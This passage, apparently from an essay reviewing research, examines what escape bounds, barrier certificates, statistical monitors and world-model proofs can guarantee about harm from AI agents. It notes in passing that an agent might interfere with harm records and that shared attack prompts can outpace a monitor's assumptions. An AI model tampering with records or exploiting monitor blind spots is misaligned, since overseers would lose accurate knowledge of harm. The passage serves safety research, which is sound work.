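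If c is zero, V_t is a nonnegative supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches v is at most V_0/v. V_t/v is then a barrier certificate, but only for the estimated risks. Banerjee and Raju call such drift conditions strong and say that engineers must establish them for each system.

### What an escape bound for an agent would need

An escape bound requires a definition of harm that someone can check. A sensor can detect when a robot arm has left its workspace, but harm from an agent's bad medical advice may appear months later and may never be traced to the advice. A classifier that catches only 80 percent of harmful conversations makes the harm rate look a fifth lower than it is, and the underestimate grows if users learn which harms it misses.

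An agent might also interfere with the records. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when the system records harm. Both make the same predictions while the recording works, but if it fails, the data fit the second theory better, even though the first is correct. They suggest keeping both theories in the cautious set and counting interference with the records as harm, so that a guardrail might block the first attempt.

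The bound also needs a quantity to serve as the barrier B. The drift condition would have to hold in every state the agent can reach, where a state includes the agent's memory, its files and the tools it can use. In the robot-arm experiment, B was an unverified neural network.

A monitor for a single run could use the exact probability that the run will fail, given the agent's actions so far. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio in E-valuator is the current odds of failure divided by the starting odds, so a monitor with exact estimates could calculate this probability. The probability starts at the usual failure rate, which was 10 percent for the maths problems that Schirmer and colleagues gave to Claude Haiku 4.5.

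If every run in an endless series carries the same risk, harm is certain, so B has to be at least 1 from the start. The engineer needs a way to stop the risk from accumulating, such as access controls that prevent the agent from making payments whatever it reads or writes. The states in which these controls work would have to form a robust invariant set for that kind of harm.

Finally, the engineer needs limits on how users and surroundings can change. For a mechanical system, she may know how large a disturbance can be. An agent's disturbances include messages from people trying to make it misbehave, who can share what works, so the risk can rise sharply overnight with no change to the agent. Opoku and Banahene address drifting conditions by assuming a limit on how fast the risk can change as new runs become less like the old ones. An attacker who finds an effective prompt may make the risk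 rise faster than that limit allows. The alternative is a bound that holds for the worst possible message, which requires no predictions about users but may leave the agent with very little it can safely do.

### Proof from a model or evidence from use

David Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed the guaranteed-safe AI framework, want proofs relative to a world model. As Bengio and colleagues summarise their case, other safety-critical systems already have quantitative guarantees, and AI systems that match or exceed human abilities and could act dangerously should have them too. Current deep-learning methods do not reliably make systems act as intended. Tests can't cover every possible request, and a test that finds nothing wrong gives no guarantee. An escape bound must cover situations that have never occurred, which a proof can do.

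The hard part is building the world model and calculating with it. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to estimate posteriors over theories of realistic size, how to find a cautious theory quickly enough to check each action, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the risk estimate. It is also unclear whether the wider programme can succeed.

Statistical monitoring needs far less than a proof does. The test by Richter and colleagues works through an ordinary programming interface, so a regulator could use it without seeing inside the model. Zhang and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee holds even after unforeseen changes. A monitor can also reveal that a world model is out of date, which the original proof cannot do. But a monitor relies on behaviour that has already occurred, so its alarm may come too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

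What each approach can guarantee depends on the harm. Access controls largely determine whether an agent can delete a backup or send a payment, and they are ordinary software that engineers can model and sometimes verify. No comparable model exists of the people an agent might persuade to do something dangerous. For harms of that kind, these monitors can currently provide at most a bound on the recent rate, and only if someone can recognise and label the harm.
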